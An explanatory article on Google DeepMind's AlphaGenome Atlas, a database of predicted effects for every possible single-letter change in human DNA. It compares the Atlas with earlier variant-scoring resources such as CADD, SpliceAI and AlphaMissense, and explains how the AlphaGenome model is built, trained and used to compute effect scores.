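# AlphaGenome Atlas: Google DeepMind's predicted effects for every single-letter change in human DNA

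## What AlphaGenome Atlas is and the problem it addresses

On 8 September 2026, Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome Atlas, a database that records what an AI model predicts would happen inside cells if any single letter of human DNA changed into another. Geneticists call such a change a single-nucleotide variant, or SNV. The database covers all of the about 9 billion possible SNVs and takes up roughly a petabyte (a million gigabytes), more than 30 times the size of the AlphaFold Database, the company's catalogue of predicted protein structures.

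Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), divides the release into four parts. Most of the data consists of effect scores, each of which predicts how far a variant would shift one laboratory measurement in one type of cell or tissue, such as the activity of a gene in the liver. The AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score is a single number per variant that lets researchers rank variants by their predicted impact. Feature attributions split each AVI score into contributions, so that a user can see whether a high score comes from, say, a damaged protein or a disturbance in gene activity. The fourth part is a collection of more than 2,500 motifs, which are short DNA sequences that recur across the genome, together with their locations.

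A research paper by Cheng, Taylor, Nicolaisen and colleagues accompanied the release. Citing the paper, Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*, reports an average of about 27,000 effect scores per variant. That comes to about 240 trillion scores across 9 billion variants. The team also scored more than 100 million indels (short insertions or deletions of DNA letters) that population studies had found in people.

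### DNA, genes and the 98%

DNA is a molecule of two long chains wound around each other. Each chain is made of four kinds of chemical unit, written as the letters A, C, G and T. An A on one chain always pairs with a T on the other, and a C with a G, so the letters of one chain are enough to record both. Researchers compare everyone's DNA with a standard sequence, the reference genome. *The average individual genome* (Wright, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) gives its length as about 3.1 billion letters, which lie on 22 numbered chromosomes, the X and Y chromosomes and a small ring of DNA in the mitochondria.

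The figure of 9 billion follows directly. At any position the reference genome has one letter, the reference allele, and any of the three other letters could take its place as the alternative allele. Where the reference has a G, the possible SNVs are G to A, G to C and G to T:

3 billion positions × 3 alternative letters ≈ 9 billion SNVs

Most possible SNVs appear in no catalogue of observed variants, but predictions for them can still be useful because clinics may encounter them in patients. Wright and colleagues estimate that a person is born with about 57 SNVs that neither parent has. Across 8 billion living people, that comes to some 460 billion new mutations, or about 50 for every possible SNV. Mutations do not occur evenly, and no embryo survives some of them, but almost any SNV that a person can live with probably exists in someone alive today.

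The effect of a single-letter change depends on where in the genome it falls. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into a related molecule, RNA. In 19,871 human genes, the RNA carries instructions for making a protein, written in three-letter units called codons. Most codons stand for one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Protein-coding letters make up about 1.2% of the genome by Wright and colleagues' count; *AlphaGenome Atlas* (Kohli and Avsec, 2026) gives the more usual round figure of 2%. The other 98% or so is non-coding DNA. Much of it has no known function, but part of it controls which genes are active, in which cells and how strongly. This control, called gene regulation, is the main reason a neuron and a liver cell can be so different despite having the same DNA.

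An SNV in coding DNA may swap one amino acid for another, or turn a codon into a stop signal that cuts the protein short. Single coding variants can cause sickle cell anaemia and Tay-Sachs disease (Scientific American, *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*). Many coding variants don't change the protein, because several codons stand for the same amino acid. The median genome in Wright and colleagues' survey has about 11,100 of these silent variants and 9,600 that alter an amino acid.

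Even a silent variant can do damage by disrupting splicing. The initial RNA copy of a gene contains long stretches, called introns, that the cell cuts out before joining the rest and making a protein. Short sequences mark where to cut. An SNV that destroys one of these marks, or creates a false one, can leave the protein with a missing or extra piece. Among the 11,100 silent variants, Wright and colleagues found 23 that SpliceAI, an earlier prediction program, flags as likely to disrupt splicing. Variants deep inside introns can also disrupt splicing, and methods that look only at codons miss them.

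Other variants change the amount of a protein without changing its form. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to particular short DNA sequences and raise or lower the activity of genes. Changing one letter in a binding site can weaken or strengthen that binding. For example, a well-known SNV on chromosome 8, rs6983267, changes a G to a T in a region that geneticists associate with cancer risk. Dutta, Obusan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS*, looked it up in a database of binding experiments. Across 15 experiments, the transcription factor FOXA1 bound the G version more often than the T version.

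Many binding sites lie in enhancers, stretches of non-coding DNA that raise the activity of a gene, often from far away. Mutations can break an enhancer and occasionally create a new one. This happens near *TAL1*, a gene that can drive T-cell leukaemia. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, the paper on the model behind the Atlas, covers three groups of mutations found around this gene in patients' cancer cells: a cluster in front of it, an SNV inside one of its introns, and another group beyond its far end. The groups on either side of the gene create new enhancers. All three groups make *TAL1* overactive without changing the DNA that codes for its protein.

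### Why most variants are hard to interpret

Wright and colleagues surveyed the genomes of nearly 880,000 adults in Britain and the United States. A typical person differs from the reference genome at 4.3 to 5.3 million places, and the vast majority of these differences are unlikely to have any measurable effect. In genes linked to single-gene disorders, the average person has only one to three rare variants listed as disease-causing or probably disease-causing in ClinVar, a public archive of laboratories' variant classifications. Most of these variants do not harm the carrier, because the disorder appears only in people who inherit two faulty copies of the gene.

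A doctor looking for the cause of a rare disease therefore starts by ruling out common variants, because a variant that many healthy people have is unlikely to explain a severe and rare condition. This removes more than 98% of the list, but the remaining 1.5% is still roughly 65,000 to 80,000 rare variants per person, nearly all in non-coding DNA.

For a long time, researchers usually went on to discard the non-coding variants as well. According to *Genome-wide compendium and functional assessment of in vivo heart enhancers*, a study that mapped more than 80,000 likely enhancers active in the human heart, early analyses of whole genomes concentrated on the coding 2% because researchers lacked the maps and tools to judge anything else. Coding variants are easier to interpret because a codon table shows which amino acid a variant changes, although the consequences for the protein take more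 effort to work out, but no such table exists for regulatory DNA. A non-coding variant may affect transcription factor binding, RNA splicing or some other process, and may do so in only one cell type (Switzerland Omics, 2026).

Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of large numbers of people to find variants that are more common in those with a given disease or trait. Dutta and colleagues write that more than 90% of the disease-associated variants from these studies lie in non-coding regions, the neglected 98% of the genome. Because people inherit neighbouring variants together in blocks, a typical hit is a group of dozens of variants, and the association alone cannot show which of them affects the disease or trait.

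A laboratory can determine the effect of an individual variant by putting it into cells and measuring what changes. According to *An Atlas of Variant Effects to understand the genome at nucleotide resolution*, which sets out the plans of an international alliance of experimenters, researchers have mostly done this one variant at a time, often long after the variant first turned up in a patient. The alliance (a separate project from Google DeepMind's, despite the similar name) wants to switch to multiplexed assays, which test every possible single-letter change in a gene or regulatory element at once, and eventually to cover the whole genome that way.

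In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe the obstacles to measuring variant effects in regulatory DNA. The assays that handle the most sequences test them outside their natural place in the chromosome, where they may behave differently. Editing the variant into its natural place avoids this problem, but so far works only at a limited set of sites and in cell types that tolerate the procedure. Studies that relate people's variants to the activity of their genes need no editing, but they have little power to detect the effects of rare variants and mostly depend on tissues that are easy to sample, which rules out the living brain. One editing experiment that the Atlas team and its partners ran on part of a single gene tested 796 variants in five cell lines. Testing all 9 billion possible single-letter changes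 would take more than 11 million experiments of that size.

A model that predicts the results of such measurements from the DNA sequence alone does not have these limits of scale, but its predictions still need checking against experiments when a decision depends on them.

### AlphaGenome, the Atlas and AVI

AlphaGenome is a model that Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in June 2025, more than a year before the Atlas. It takes a stretch of DNA sequence and predicts the results of many kinds of laboratory measurement along it. To estimate a variant's effect, a researcher runs the model once with the reference allele and once with the alternative allele, then compares the two outputs.

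AlphaGenome Atlas stores AlphaGenome's predictions for every SNV, so users can look them up instead of running the model. Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that this would streamline his laboratory's work considerably, since nobody there would have to compute anything. But the effect scores in the Atlas are no more accurate than the model that produced them. If AlphaGenome's predictions are wrong for a certain kind of enhancer, the Atlas will contain the same error wherever that kind of enhancer occurs.

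AVI is a second, much smaller model. It condenses AlphaGenome's effect scores for a variant into ten numbers and combines them with other evidence, including how well evolution has preserved the position and the predictions of AlphaMissense, an earlier Google DeepMind model for protein-altering variants. Users mostly see the result as a rank, not a probability of disease. An AVI score of 10 places a variant in the top 10% of the genome by predicted impact, and a score of 30 places it in the top 0.1%. A high score doesn't necessarily reflect AlphaGenome's predictions, because a variant can get one largely by damaging a protein. Switzerland Omics therefore points out that when AVI performs well in a test, this isn't automatically evidence that AlphaGenome predicts gene regulation well.

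The variant on chromosome 8 illustrates the different uses of the effect scores and the AVI score. When Dutta and colleagues queried the Atlas for rs6983267, they got 1,617 predictions about transcription factor binding alone. Of the four factors they were studying, FOXA1 had the largest predicted change, in agreement with the binding experiments. The AVI score for the variant was a single number, the same for every factor. It could indicate that the variant deserved attention but not which protein was involved, and they left it out of their procedure for identifying the protein.

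The 9 billion predictions in AlphaGenome Atlas come from the original AlphaGenome model, which Gayoso and colleagues have since renamed AlphaGenome 1. They describe a newer model, AlphaGenome 2, which is better at telling cell types apart. They also offer a different "atlas" of links between enhancers and genes, along with scores for 7 million common variants.

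## Earlier catalogues of precomputed variant scores

Geneticists had been looking up stored predictions for more than a decade before the Atlas. A laboratory sequences a patient's DNA, lists the variants, looks up each one's score in a table and examines the highest-scoring variants first. Switzerland Omics points out that the Atlas fits into this routine, and that the biological information behind the lookup is new.

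Storing predictions works well in genetics because the number of possible SNVs is large but fixed. One group with enough computing power can score them all, and everyone else can look up the results. The earlier catalogues differ in which variants they cover, what evidence they use and how much users can learn from a score about a variant's effect.

### Scores built on evolution

If a position has kept the same letter in humans, mice and whales, natural selection has probably removed changes there because they harmed the animals that carried them. Conservation scores apply this reasoning to each position in the genome. They are computed from an alignment, which lines up matching positions in the genomes of many species. One score, phyloP, measures whether a position has changed more slowly than it would have without selection. Another, phastCons, estimates the probability that the position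 belongs to a conserved stretch. Neither needs patient data. *CADD v1.7* (Schubach, Maass and colleagues, 2024) uses versions from the Zoonomia project, whose alignment covers 241 mammals.

A conservation score is assigned to a position, so a change from G to A gets the same score as a change from G to C. It can also miss important regulatory DNA. Regulatory elements appear and disappear quickly in evolution, and an element that matters in humans may have no counterpart in other mammals (Vitsios, Dhindsa and colleagues, 2021, *Prioritizing non-coding regions based on human genomic constraint and sequence context*).

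CADD (Combined Annotation Dependent Depletion) merges conservation with many other kinds of evidence. For about a decade it was one of the few methods that could score SNVs anywhere in the genome. Researchers know the health effects of so few variants that it is hard to train a program on them directly, so CADD's developers assembled two much larger sets. The first contains about 14 million SNVs and 1.7 million indels that arose in the human lineage after it split from the other apes. These variants have survived natural selection, so most of them should be harmless. The second, equally large, consists of random mutations simulated at realistic rates. Many of these would be harmless too, but some would be harmful because selection has had no chance to remove them.

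The developers then describe each variant with more than 100 annotations, such as conservation, the effect on the protein and laboratory data on regulatory activity. A logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of these inputs, estimates which of the two sets a variant is more likely to come from. A variant scores higher the more it resembles the simulated set.

This raw score has no fixed meaning, so CADD converts it into a rank among all possible SNVs on the PHRED scale:

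scaled score = −10 × log₁₀(rank ÷ number of possible SNVs)

A variant that ranks 90 millionth out of 9 billion is at the edge of the top 1% and has a scaled score of 20. AVI uses the same scale. Schubach and colleagues advise against a universal cutoff between harmful and harmless variants, because the right cutoff depends on factors such as the severity of the disease and the time available for follow-up.

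They also acknowledge that CADD works better in coding DNA than in noncoding DNA, mostly because it has few inputs that capture molecular effects in noncoding DNA. They would have liked to add predictions from Enformer, a large model that predicts regulatory activity from more than 100,000 letters of DNA sequence. But Enformer needed around four seconds per variant on one graphics processor, so scoring 9 billion SNVs that way would take more than 1,100 years.

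They instead trained a much smaller network that uses only 500 letters around the variant. They trained it on data showing which stretches of DNA were open (accessible to proteins) in seven cell lines. The small network predicted the results of experiments on promoters (the sequences where the copying of a gene begins) and enhancers about as well as Enformer did. Adding it improved CADD's performance on nearly all the regulatory elements in the test. The final CADD score is still one number, which doesn't indicate which cell type a variant acts in or whether the variant raises or lowers a gene's activity.

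### Alternatives for non-coding DNA

Researchers at AstraZeneca and colleagues developed JARVIS for non-coding regions. It relies on differences among people instead of differences among species. One of its main inputs is gwRVIS, a score that Vitsios and colleagues calculated from the genomes of 62,784 people. They moved a 3,000-letter window along the genome one letter at a time. In each window they counted all the variants and the common ones, those with an allele frequency above 0.1%. If a window has fewer common variants than expected from its total, natural selection is probably keeping new variants there rare.

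By this measure, the parts of the genome least tolerant of variation were non-coding elements that have barely changed since the ancestors of humans and chickens separated, even though the calculation used no information about other species. These elements were less tolerant than protein-coding DNA.

JARVIS feeds gwRVIS into a neural network along with the surrounding 3,000 letters of sequence and data on the region's regulatory activity. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a variant is to cause disease. Unlike CADD, JARVIS was trained on clinical labels, using 521 non-coding variants that ClinVar lists as causing or probably causing disease and an equal number of presumably harmless ones.

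When Vitsios and colleagues tested the network on variants held back from training, a harmful variant scored higher than a harmless one 94% of the time. This figure overstates the method's accuracy, because the harmful non-coding variants came from ClinVar and tended to lie close to genes, while most of the harmless ones did not. With harmless variants at similar distances from genes, the figure fell to 80%.

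The GPN models, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, apply language-model methods to DNA. They are trained to predict hidden letters from the letters around them. A variant's score is based on how much less probable the alternative letter is than the reference letter. The models can therefore distinguish between the three possible SNVs at a position, which conservation scores cannot do.

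The first GPN model worked on plant genomes. Its successor for the human genome, GPN-MSA, also uses the matching sequences of other vertebrates. GPN-Star adds the evolutionary tree that connects the species, because a letter shared by two distant relatives is stronger evidence of selection than one shared by two close relatives. None of these models needs clinical labels. Their scores show how unusual a change would be in evolutionary terms, but not whether it would affect splicing, transcription factor binding or something else.

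### Splicing predictions

SpliceAI covers only splicing, but in more detail. It comes from Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencing machines. *Predicting splicing from primary sequence with deep learning* (Jaganathan, 2020) describes how it works. For each position in a gene, a neural network takes in 10,000 letters of surrounding sequence and estimates whether the position is a splice donor (the start of an intron), a splice acceptor (the end of one) or neither. The developers trained the network on the known splice sites of reference genes, without using any variants.

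Like AlphaGenome, SpliceAI scores a variant by comparing its predictions for the two alleles. It outputs four numbers between 0 and 1, for the gain or loss of a donor and the gain or loss of an acceptor, and the positions where the changes occur. In Illumina's example, a C-to-T variant in the gene *RYR1* raises the probability of a donor two letters away by 0.91, so it probably creates a false splice site. The variant's overall score is the largest of the four numbers, and the recommended cutoff is 0.5.

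Illumina's table of precomputed SpliceAI scores covers every possible SNV within genes, every one-letter insertion and every deletion of one to four letters. The scores are more reliable near exons, the parts of a gene that remain after splicing. Among variants that changed at least 30% of a gene's RNA copies, SpliceAI detected 71% of those near exons but only 41% of those deep inside introns. Jaganathan and colleagues also examined cells from 28 people with autism who had new mutations that SpliceAI predicted would disrupt splicing, and found abnormal RNA from the affected gene in 21 of the 28. The other seven predictions could be wrong, but the cells came from blood, so the disruption could also occur only in other tissues, such as the brain.

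SpliceAI makes the same prediction for every tissue. Zeng and Li (2022), in *Predicting RNA splicing from DNA sequence using Pangolin*, tried to overcome this with Pangolin, a similar network that predicts how often cells use each splice site in the heart, liver, brain and testis. They trained it on data from humans, macaques, rats and mice. In an experiment on 27,733 variants, Pangolin was better than SpliceAI at picking out those that strongly disrupted splicing, with an AUPRC of 0.56 against 0.47. Differences between tissues remained hard to predict. For splice sites whose use varied considerably, the median correlation between predicted and measured differences was only 0.43.

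Pangolin also gives less detail about the type of change. Wang, Connelly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal splicing variants revealed by deep-learning integration of single-cell sQTL mapping* that it reports the gain or loss of a splice site without distinguishing donors from acceptors, so they used both programs to search for variants that alter splicing during influenza infection. *Computational prediction of human deep intronic variation* lists Pangolin among the programs that researchers had to run themselves, while some other splicing tools offered precomputed scores.

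Stored scores can also go out of date. The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, runs a website that calculates SpliceAI and Pangolin scores on request. In May 2023 it stopped showing Illumina's precomputed scores, which could differ from new ones because Illumina had used an old catalogue of genes and had looked for changes only within 50 letters of each variant.

### Collections of scores for protein-altering variants

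By 2011, several programs could estimate whether an amino acid change would damage a protein, but researchers had to query separate databases and websites to compare their predictions. Liu, Jian and Boerwinkle (2011) combined the predictions of four popular programs in one database, dbNSFP. The current version has scores from 34 programs, including CADD and AlphaMissense, along with several conservation scores. It covers about 81.5 million possible SNVs that alter a protein and 2.2 million at splice sites. New versions come out every three to four months. A recent switch to a newer catalogue of genes added 1.6 million SNVs that the old catalogue had not placed in coding DNA or at splice sites.

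With so many scores in one place, users can see how often the programs disagree. *dbNSFP v4* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared 20 programs that classify variants as harmful or harmless, and found that the median agreement between two programs was 65%. The pairs that agreed most often tended to share training data, so in some cases agreement is weak evidence that a classification is correct.

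The same paper shows how much a program's apparent accuracy depends on the test. Liu and colleagues compared disease-causing variants that ClinVar had recently added with two groups of variants from gnomAD, a database of population DNA. The best program ranked the disease-causing variant above a common variant 99.9% of the time, but above a variant that gnomAD had recorded only once about 84% of the time. Doctors looking for the cause of a rare disease have the harder task, because they have already discarded the common variants.

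### AlphaMissense

Google DeepMind's predecessor to the Atlas covered missense variants, the SNVs that replace one amino acid in a protein with another. For example, changing the codon CAG to CGG replaces glutamine with arginine. The company's model for these variants, AlphaMissense, is adapted from AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence.

AlphaFold was a useful starting point because the effect of a substitution depends on where in the protein it occurs. A change in the tightly packed core may be more disruptive than one in a loose loop on the surface. AlphaMissense combines this structural context with information from related proteins about which amino acids evolution has allowed at each position. According to Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023), it gives each variant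 a score between 0 and 1 that roughly expresses the likelihood that the variant is harmful, but doesn't predict how the variant would change the protein's structure or stability.

The developers trained AlphaFold further for this new task, using data on how often variants occur in humans and closely related primates. They labelled variants that are common in these populations as harmless and variants that nobody has observed as harmful. Many of the "harmful" labels must be wrong, because researchers had seen only a little over 4 million of the 71 million possible missense variants in people, and many of the rest are probably harmless but rare. The labels are still informative on average, because natural selection keeps harmful variants from becoming common.

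Because this approach doesn't use the clinical labels in ClinVar, the developers could test the model on ClinVar afterwards. Some competing methods had trained on ClinVar, which probably inflated their test results. AlphaMissense still outperformed them, and it also had the highest average correlation with laboratory measurements of variants in 25 proteins.

The catalogue that Google DeepMind released in September 2023 covers all 71 million missense variants:

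| AlphaMissense category | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Likely harmless | 57% | 40 million |
| Likely harmful | 32% | 23 million |
| Uncertain | 11% | 8 million |

By comparison, human experts had classified about 0.1% of them. The developers set the cutoffs so that 90% of the model's classifications were correct on a set of known disease variants. The release also includes scores for 216 million amino acid substitutions. This number is larger because most substitutions require changing two or three letters of the codon, and an SNV changes only one.

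### Independent tests of AlphaMissense

Later studies mostly confirmed that AlphaMissense performs well on average. *Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits* compared 24 programs on data that none of them had used in training. For genes in which rare variants influence a known trait, the study checked how well each program's scores matched the traits of people who carried them. AlphaMissense came first in both the UK Biobank and the American *All of Us* cohort.

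*Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* compared the model's predictions with clinical classifications. Among variants with a firm classification, AlphaMissense identified 1,352 of 1,576 harmful ones (86%) and 132 of 184 harmless ones (72%). Agreement across all variants was much lower, at 1,887 of 5,845, mainly because 4,085 had no firm classification and the study counted it as a disagreement whenever AlphaMissense called one of these harmful or harmless. These cases make up 93% of the mismatches.

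Even firm classifications can be unreliable. *Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants*, a study of inherited eye diseases, cautions that some ClinVar entries rest on an expert panel's review and others on a single laboratory's report. Entries also change as new evidence appears. Errors in ClinVar can make AlphaMissense look less accurate than it is. This may have happened with *CFTR*, the cystic fibrosis gene. *Analysis of AlphaMissense data in different protein groups and structural context* found that AlphaMissense agreed well with a specialist database for this gene, but questioned the quality of ClinVar's data.

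The average also hides large errors in particular genes. *Making sense of missense* describes a test in which AlphaMissense classified 15 of 18 variants in the gene *IRF6* as harmful, although experiments had shown all 18 to be harmless. In *CPA1*, variants that give the protein a new, damaging property can cause pancreatitis, while those that only stop it from working are usually harmless. AlphaMissense often rated the second group as harmful too. It had correctly detected damage to the protein, but that damage does not necessarily cause illness.

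Adjusting the cutoffs for each gene can help. For the breast cancer gene *BRCA1*, *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* treats scores of 0.75 or more as evidence of harm and scores of 0.65 or less as evidence against it. The higher scores were about seven times as common among harmful variants as harmless ones, and only 5% of variants fell between the two cutoffs.

No cutoff can correct for effects that AlphaMissense doesn't model, such as disrupted splicing. When a missense variant does its damage this way, the amino acid change may be irrelevant. Zeng and Li estimate from their analysis of *BRCA1* that disrupted splicing could explain 5–10% of the missense variants that stop the gene from functioning.

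### From the AlphaFold Database to the Atlas

Google DeepMind presents the AlphaFold Database as the precedent for the Atlas. Before the company expanded the database in 2022, researchers had about 190,000 protein structures from experiments. The expansion gave them predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly every known protein. Google DeepMind credits much of the database's success to a website that let biologists view and analyse structures without writing code, and wanted the Atlas to be equally accessible.

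The table below compares the Atlas with the earlier catalogues of variant scores.

| Resource | Coverage | Output | What the output reveals about the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| phyloP, phastCons | Positions throughout the genome | One number per position | Only that evolution has preserved the position |
| CADD | About 9 billion SNVs; short indels on request | One rank per variant | Little, unless the user examines the underlying annotations |
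| GPN-Star | SNVs throughout the genome | One number per variant | Only that the change is unusual in evolutionary terms |
| JARVIS | Non-coding DNA | A number from 0 to 1 | No specific process or tissue |
| SpliceAI | SNVs and very short indels within genes | Four numbers and their positions | Which splice site appears or disappears, but not in which tissue |
| dbNSFP | About 84 million SNVs that alter proteins or splice sites | Scores from 34 programs | Whether the programs agree |
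| AlphaMissense | 71 million missense SNVs | A number from 0 to 1 | Probable damage to the protein, but not its nature |
| AlphaGenome Atlas | About 9 billion SNVs and over 100 million indels | About 27,000 effect scores per variant, plus the AVI score | Which molecular process changes, and in which cell type or tissue |

The difference is greatest for an SNV in an enhancer far from any gene. AlphaMissense and SpliceAI have no score for it, and CADD gives only a rank. The Atlas has separate predictions for how open the DNA is, which transcription factors bind there and how active the nearby genes are, in hundreds of human and mouse cell types and tissues. A researcher might learn that the SNV probably lowers a gene's activity in macrophages, a type of immune cell, and could then test this in the lab.

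The older resources remain useful alongside the Atlas, and not only as inputs to AVI. SpliceAI's table, for example, includes every deletion of up to four letters within genes, while the Atlas includes only insertions and deletions that population studies have found in people.

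## AlphaGenome, the model behind the predictions

Before AlphaGenome, models that predicted gene regulation from DNA sequence either used long sequences or made detailed predictions, but not both. SpliceAI makes a prediction for every letter, but it takes in only 10,000 letters, too few to include an enhancer 50,000 letters away. Enformer and a similar model, Borzoi, take in roughly 200,000 to 500,000 letters, but they predict only one value for each block of 128 or 32 letters, which blurs small features such as splice sites. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, describes a second trade-off, in which models that covered many modalities often did worse than specialized models on tasks such as splicing.

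AlphaGenome takes in about a million letters, covers all the main modalities and makes more than half of its predictions letter by letter.

### From a million letters to 5,930 tracks

Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues describe the model's design in *AlphaGenome*, a preprint from June 2025. The model's only inputs are a DNA sequence of up to 1,048,576 letters and the species, human or mouse. The maximum length is enough to include most enhancers along with the genes they act on. Of 471 experimentally confirmed links between enhancers and genes, 465 spanned less than a million letters. One of the test sequences, a stretch of chromosome 19 of the maximum length, contains *LDLR*, a gene whose protein helps clear cholesterol from the blood.

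The sequence first passes through the encoder, which is made of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small pattern detectors along the sequence and records how strongly each one responds at each position. The detectors in the first layer span 15 letters, enough to cover a typical binding site for a transcription factor. The model learns which patterns to detect during training. After each of seven rounds of convolution, the encoder keeps only the larger of every two neighbouring values, which halves the length. This reduces the 1,048,576 positions to 8,192, each representing a 128-letter segment with 1,536 numbers.

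At this point, the numbers for a segment depend only on that segment and about 500 letters on either side. Nine transformer blocks then relate distant segments to each other. For each segment, each block calculates a weight for every other segment and mixes in their information in proportion to those weights. The numbers for the start of *LDLR* can therefore depend on an enhancer hundreds of thousands of letters away.

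Alongside the transformer blocks, the model builds a grid of 512 by 512 entries, one for each pair of 2,048-letter segments. It uses the grid mainly to predict which parts of the DNA touch when the chromosome folds, but the grid also adjusts the weights in the transformer blocks.

The decoder then reverses the compression in seven steps, each doubling the number of positions, until there is again one for every letter. Compression discards the exact location of small features, so at each step the decoder adds back the encoder's output from the matching stage. The final numbers for each letter combine local detail with information from the whole stretch.

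In the last step, the model converts these numbers into tracks, mostly by taking weighted sums. It has separate weights for human and mouse tracks. For splice junctions, it instead compares pairs of possible intron starts and ends. The whole model has about 450 million parameters.

| Modality | What the tracks predict | Human tracks | Mouse tracks | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression (RNA-seq) | How much RNA the cell contains from each position | 667 | 173 | 1 letter |
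| Transcription start (CAGE, PRO-cap) | Where cells begin to copy a gene into RNA, and how often | 558 | 188 | 1 letter |
| Accessibility (DNase-seq, ATAC-seq) | Which stretches of DNA are open to proteins | 472 | 85 | 1 letter |
| Histone marks (ChIP-seq) | Where histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, carry chemical tags associated with active or silent DNA | 1,116 | 183 | 128 letters |
| Transcription factor binding (ChIP-seq) | Where a particular transcription factor binds | 1,617 | 127 | 128 letters |
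| Splicing | Where introns start and end, how often cells use each site, and which sites they join | 1,472 | 364 | 1 letter |
| Chromatin contacts (Hi-C, Micro-C) | Which distant stretches of DNA touch | 28 | 8 | 2,048 letters |

The names in brackets are laboratory methods. Most tracks combine a method with a tissue or cell type, such as RNA-seq in the liver. In the *LDLR* example, the tracks for a liver cancer cell line show RNA over the gene's exons, along with the splice sites and the junctions between them. The version of the model that made these predictions was not trained on this part of chromosome 19.

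The team also trained altered versions of the model to test which design choices mattered. Versions trained on sequences of 32,000 letters or fewer did worse than the full model, even when given a million letters as input. Training on coarser measurements reduced accuracy for splicing and accessibility but made little difference for histone marks and chromatin contacts. Training on all types of measurement together improved predictions for variants that change gene expression, while training on accessibility data alone worked well for variants that change accessibility.

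### Training data

The training data come from four public collections. ENCODE, a project that catalogues the working parts of the genome, supplied the data for most of the methods in the table. GTEx supplied more RNA measurements from human tissues, FANTOM5 supplied the CAGE data on transcription starts, and the 4D Nucleome project supplied the chromatin contact maps. Avsec and colleagues removed ENCODE experiments with serious quality problems and concentrated on untreated cells. They then averaged the results of experiments that used the same method on the same tissue or cell type.

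They paired these averages with the reference genome, even where the measurements came from many different people. The training data therefore contain no variants paired with their measured effects. AlphaGenome learns how sequence relates to activity by comparing different places in the genome, but researchers use it to predict the effect of changing a letter at one place. A model can be good at the first task and poor at the second, so the team tested them separately.

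During training, the model predicts the tracks for a stretch of DNA, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference between the predictions and the measurements. For most tracks, the program compares both the total signal across a large section of the stretch and how the signal is distributed within that section. The program also shifts each stretch at random by up to 1,024 letters and presents the opposite DNA chain half the time, so that the model does not depend on where a stretch starts or which chain it comes from.

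One training run took about four hours on 512 of Google's TPU processor cores. According to Google DeepMind, it used half as much computation as training the original Enformer.

The team trained two groups of models in this way. For testing, they divided the genome into eight sections and trained four models on six sections each, leaving one section for tuning and one for the final test. They also trained 64 models on the entire genome to serve as teachers in the next stage.

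### Distillation

Separately trained models make somewhat different errors, so the average of their predictions is usually better than any single model's prediction. But running 64 models for every variant would take 64 times as much computing as running one. Distillation avoids this extra computing by training a single model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of the 64 models, the teachers.

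The student has the same design as the teachers. The team loaded a different teacher onto each of 64 graphics processors. At every step, each teacher made predictions for a stretch of DNA, and the training program adjusted the student to bring its predictions closer to those of all 64 teachers. Training the student took about three days.

The stretches were altered copies of the reference genome. The program replaced 4% of the letters at random, or about 42,000 in a full-length stretch, and added an average of one short insertion, deletion or inversion. No laboratory has measured what cells would do with these sequences, but the student can still train on them because its targets are the teachers' predictions. This training prepares it to score variants, which also differ from the reference. When the team left out the random changes, the student became noticeably worse at predicting whether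 a variant raises or lowers a gene's expression.

A student model trained from 64 teacher models did about as well as an average of four separately trained models, and sometimes better. It takes less than a second per variant on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor and covers all tissues and cell types in the same run, which made it practical to compute predictions for the whole genome. AlphaGenome 2, by Gayoso and colleagues, instead takes a particular tissue, cell type or cell state as part of its input, so Google DeepMind's *FAQs* still recommend the first model for scoring variants in all tissues at once.

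### How an effect score is computed

One run of the model produces billions of numbers, because many tracks have a value for each of a million letters. To calculate an effect score, the scoring program compares the predictions for the two alleles, using only the part of each that is relevant to the measurement. It reduces the difference to one number per track, or one per track and gene.

For accessibility, transcription start and transcription factor binding, the relevant part is a window of 501 letters centred on the variant. The program adds up the predicted signal in the window for each allele and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

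effect score = log₂[(alternative sum + 1) ÷ (reference sum + 1)]

Suppose the signal adds up to 299 with the reference allele and 149 with the alternative. Adding 1 to each sum gives a score of log₂(150 ÷ 300) = −1, so the variant roughly halves the predicted signal. A score of +1 would mean that the signal roughly doubles, and 0 would mean no change. The added 1 prevents division by zero and keeps tiny signals from producing huge ratios. Histone marks use the same formula with a window of 2,001 letters, because some of them spread over longer stretches.

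A window around the variant would not work for gene expression, because the affected gene may be far away. The program instead averages the predicted RNA signal over the exons of each gene that lies entirely within the million letters:

effect score = log(alternative mean + 0.001) − log(reference mean + 0.001)

It repeats this for every such gene and every RNA-seq track, which is partly why a variant can have far more effect scores than there are tracks.

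For splicing, an average could hide the effect, because a variant may destroy one splice site and leave the rest of the gene unchanged. The program therefore looks for the largest change anywhere in the gene:

splice site score = max |alternative − reference|

It uses this formula both for the probability that a position is a splice site and for how often cells use the site. For splice junctions, it compares the logarithms of the predicted RNA counts instead. Avsec and colleagues combine the three splicing scores into one:

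combined splicing score = site score + usage score + (junction score ÷ 5)

They divide by 5 because junction scores commonly reach about 5, while the other two cannot exceed 1.

The chromatin contact score is the average absolute change across all the contacts of the segment that contains the variant. Like the splicing scores, it shows the size of the change but not its direction.

Insertions and deletions require an extra step because the two alleles differ in length. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* explains that the program assigns zero signal to deleted letters and represents inserted letters by their highest signal, so the remaining positions line up.

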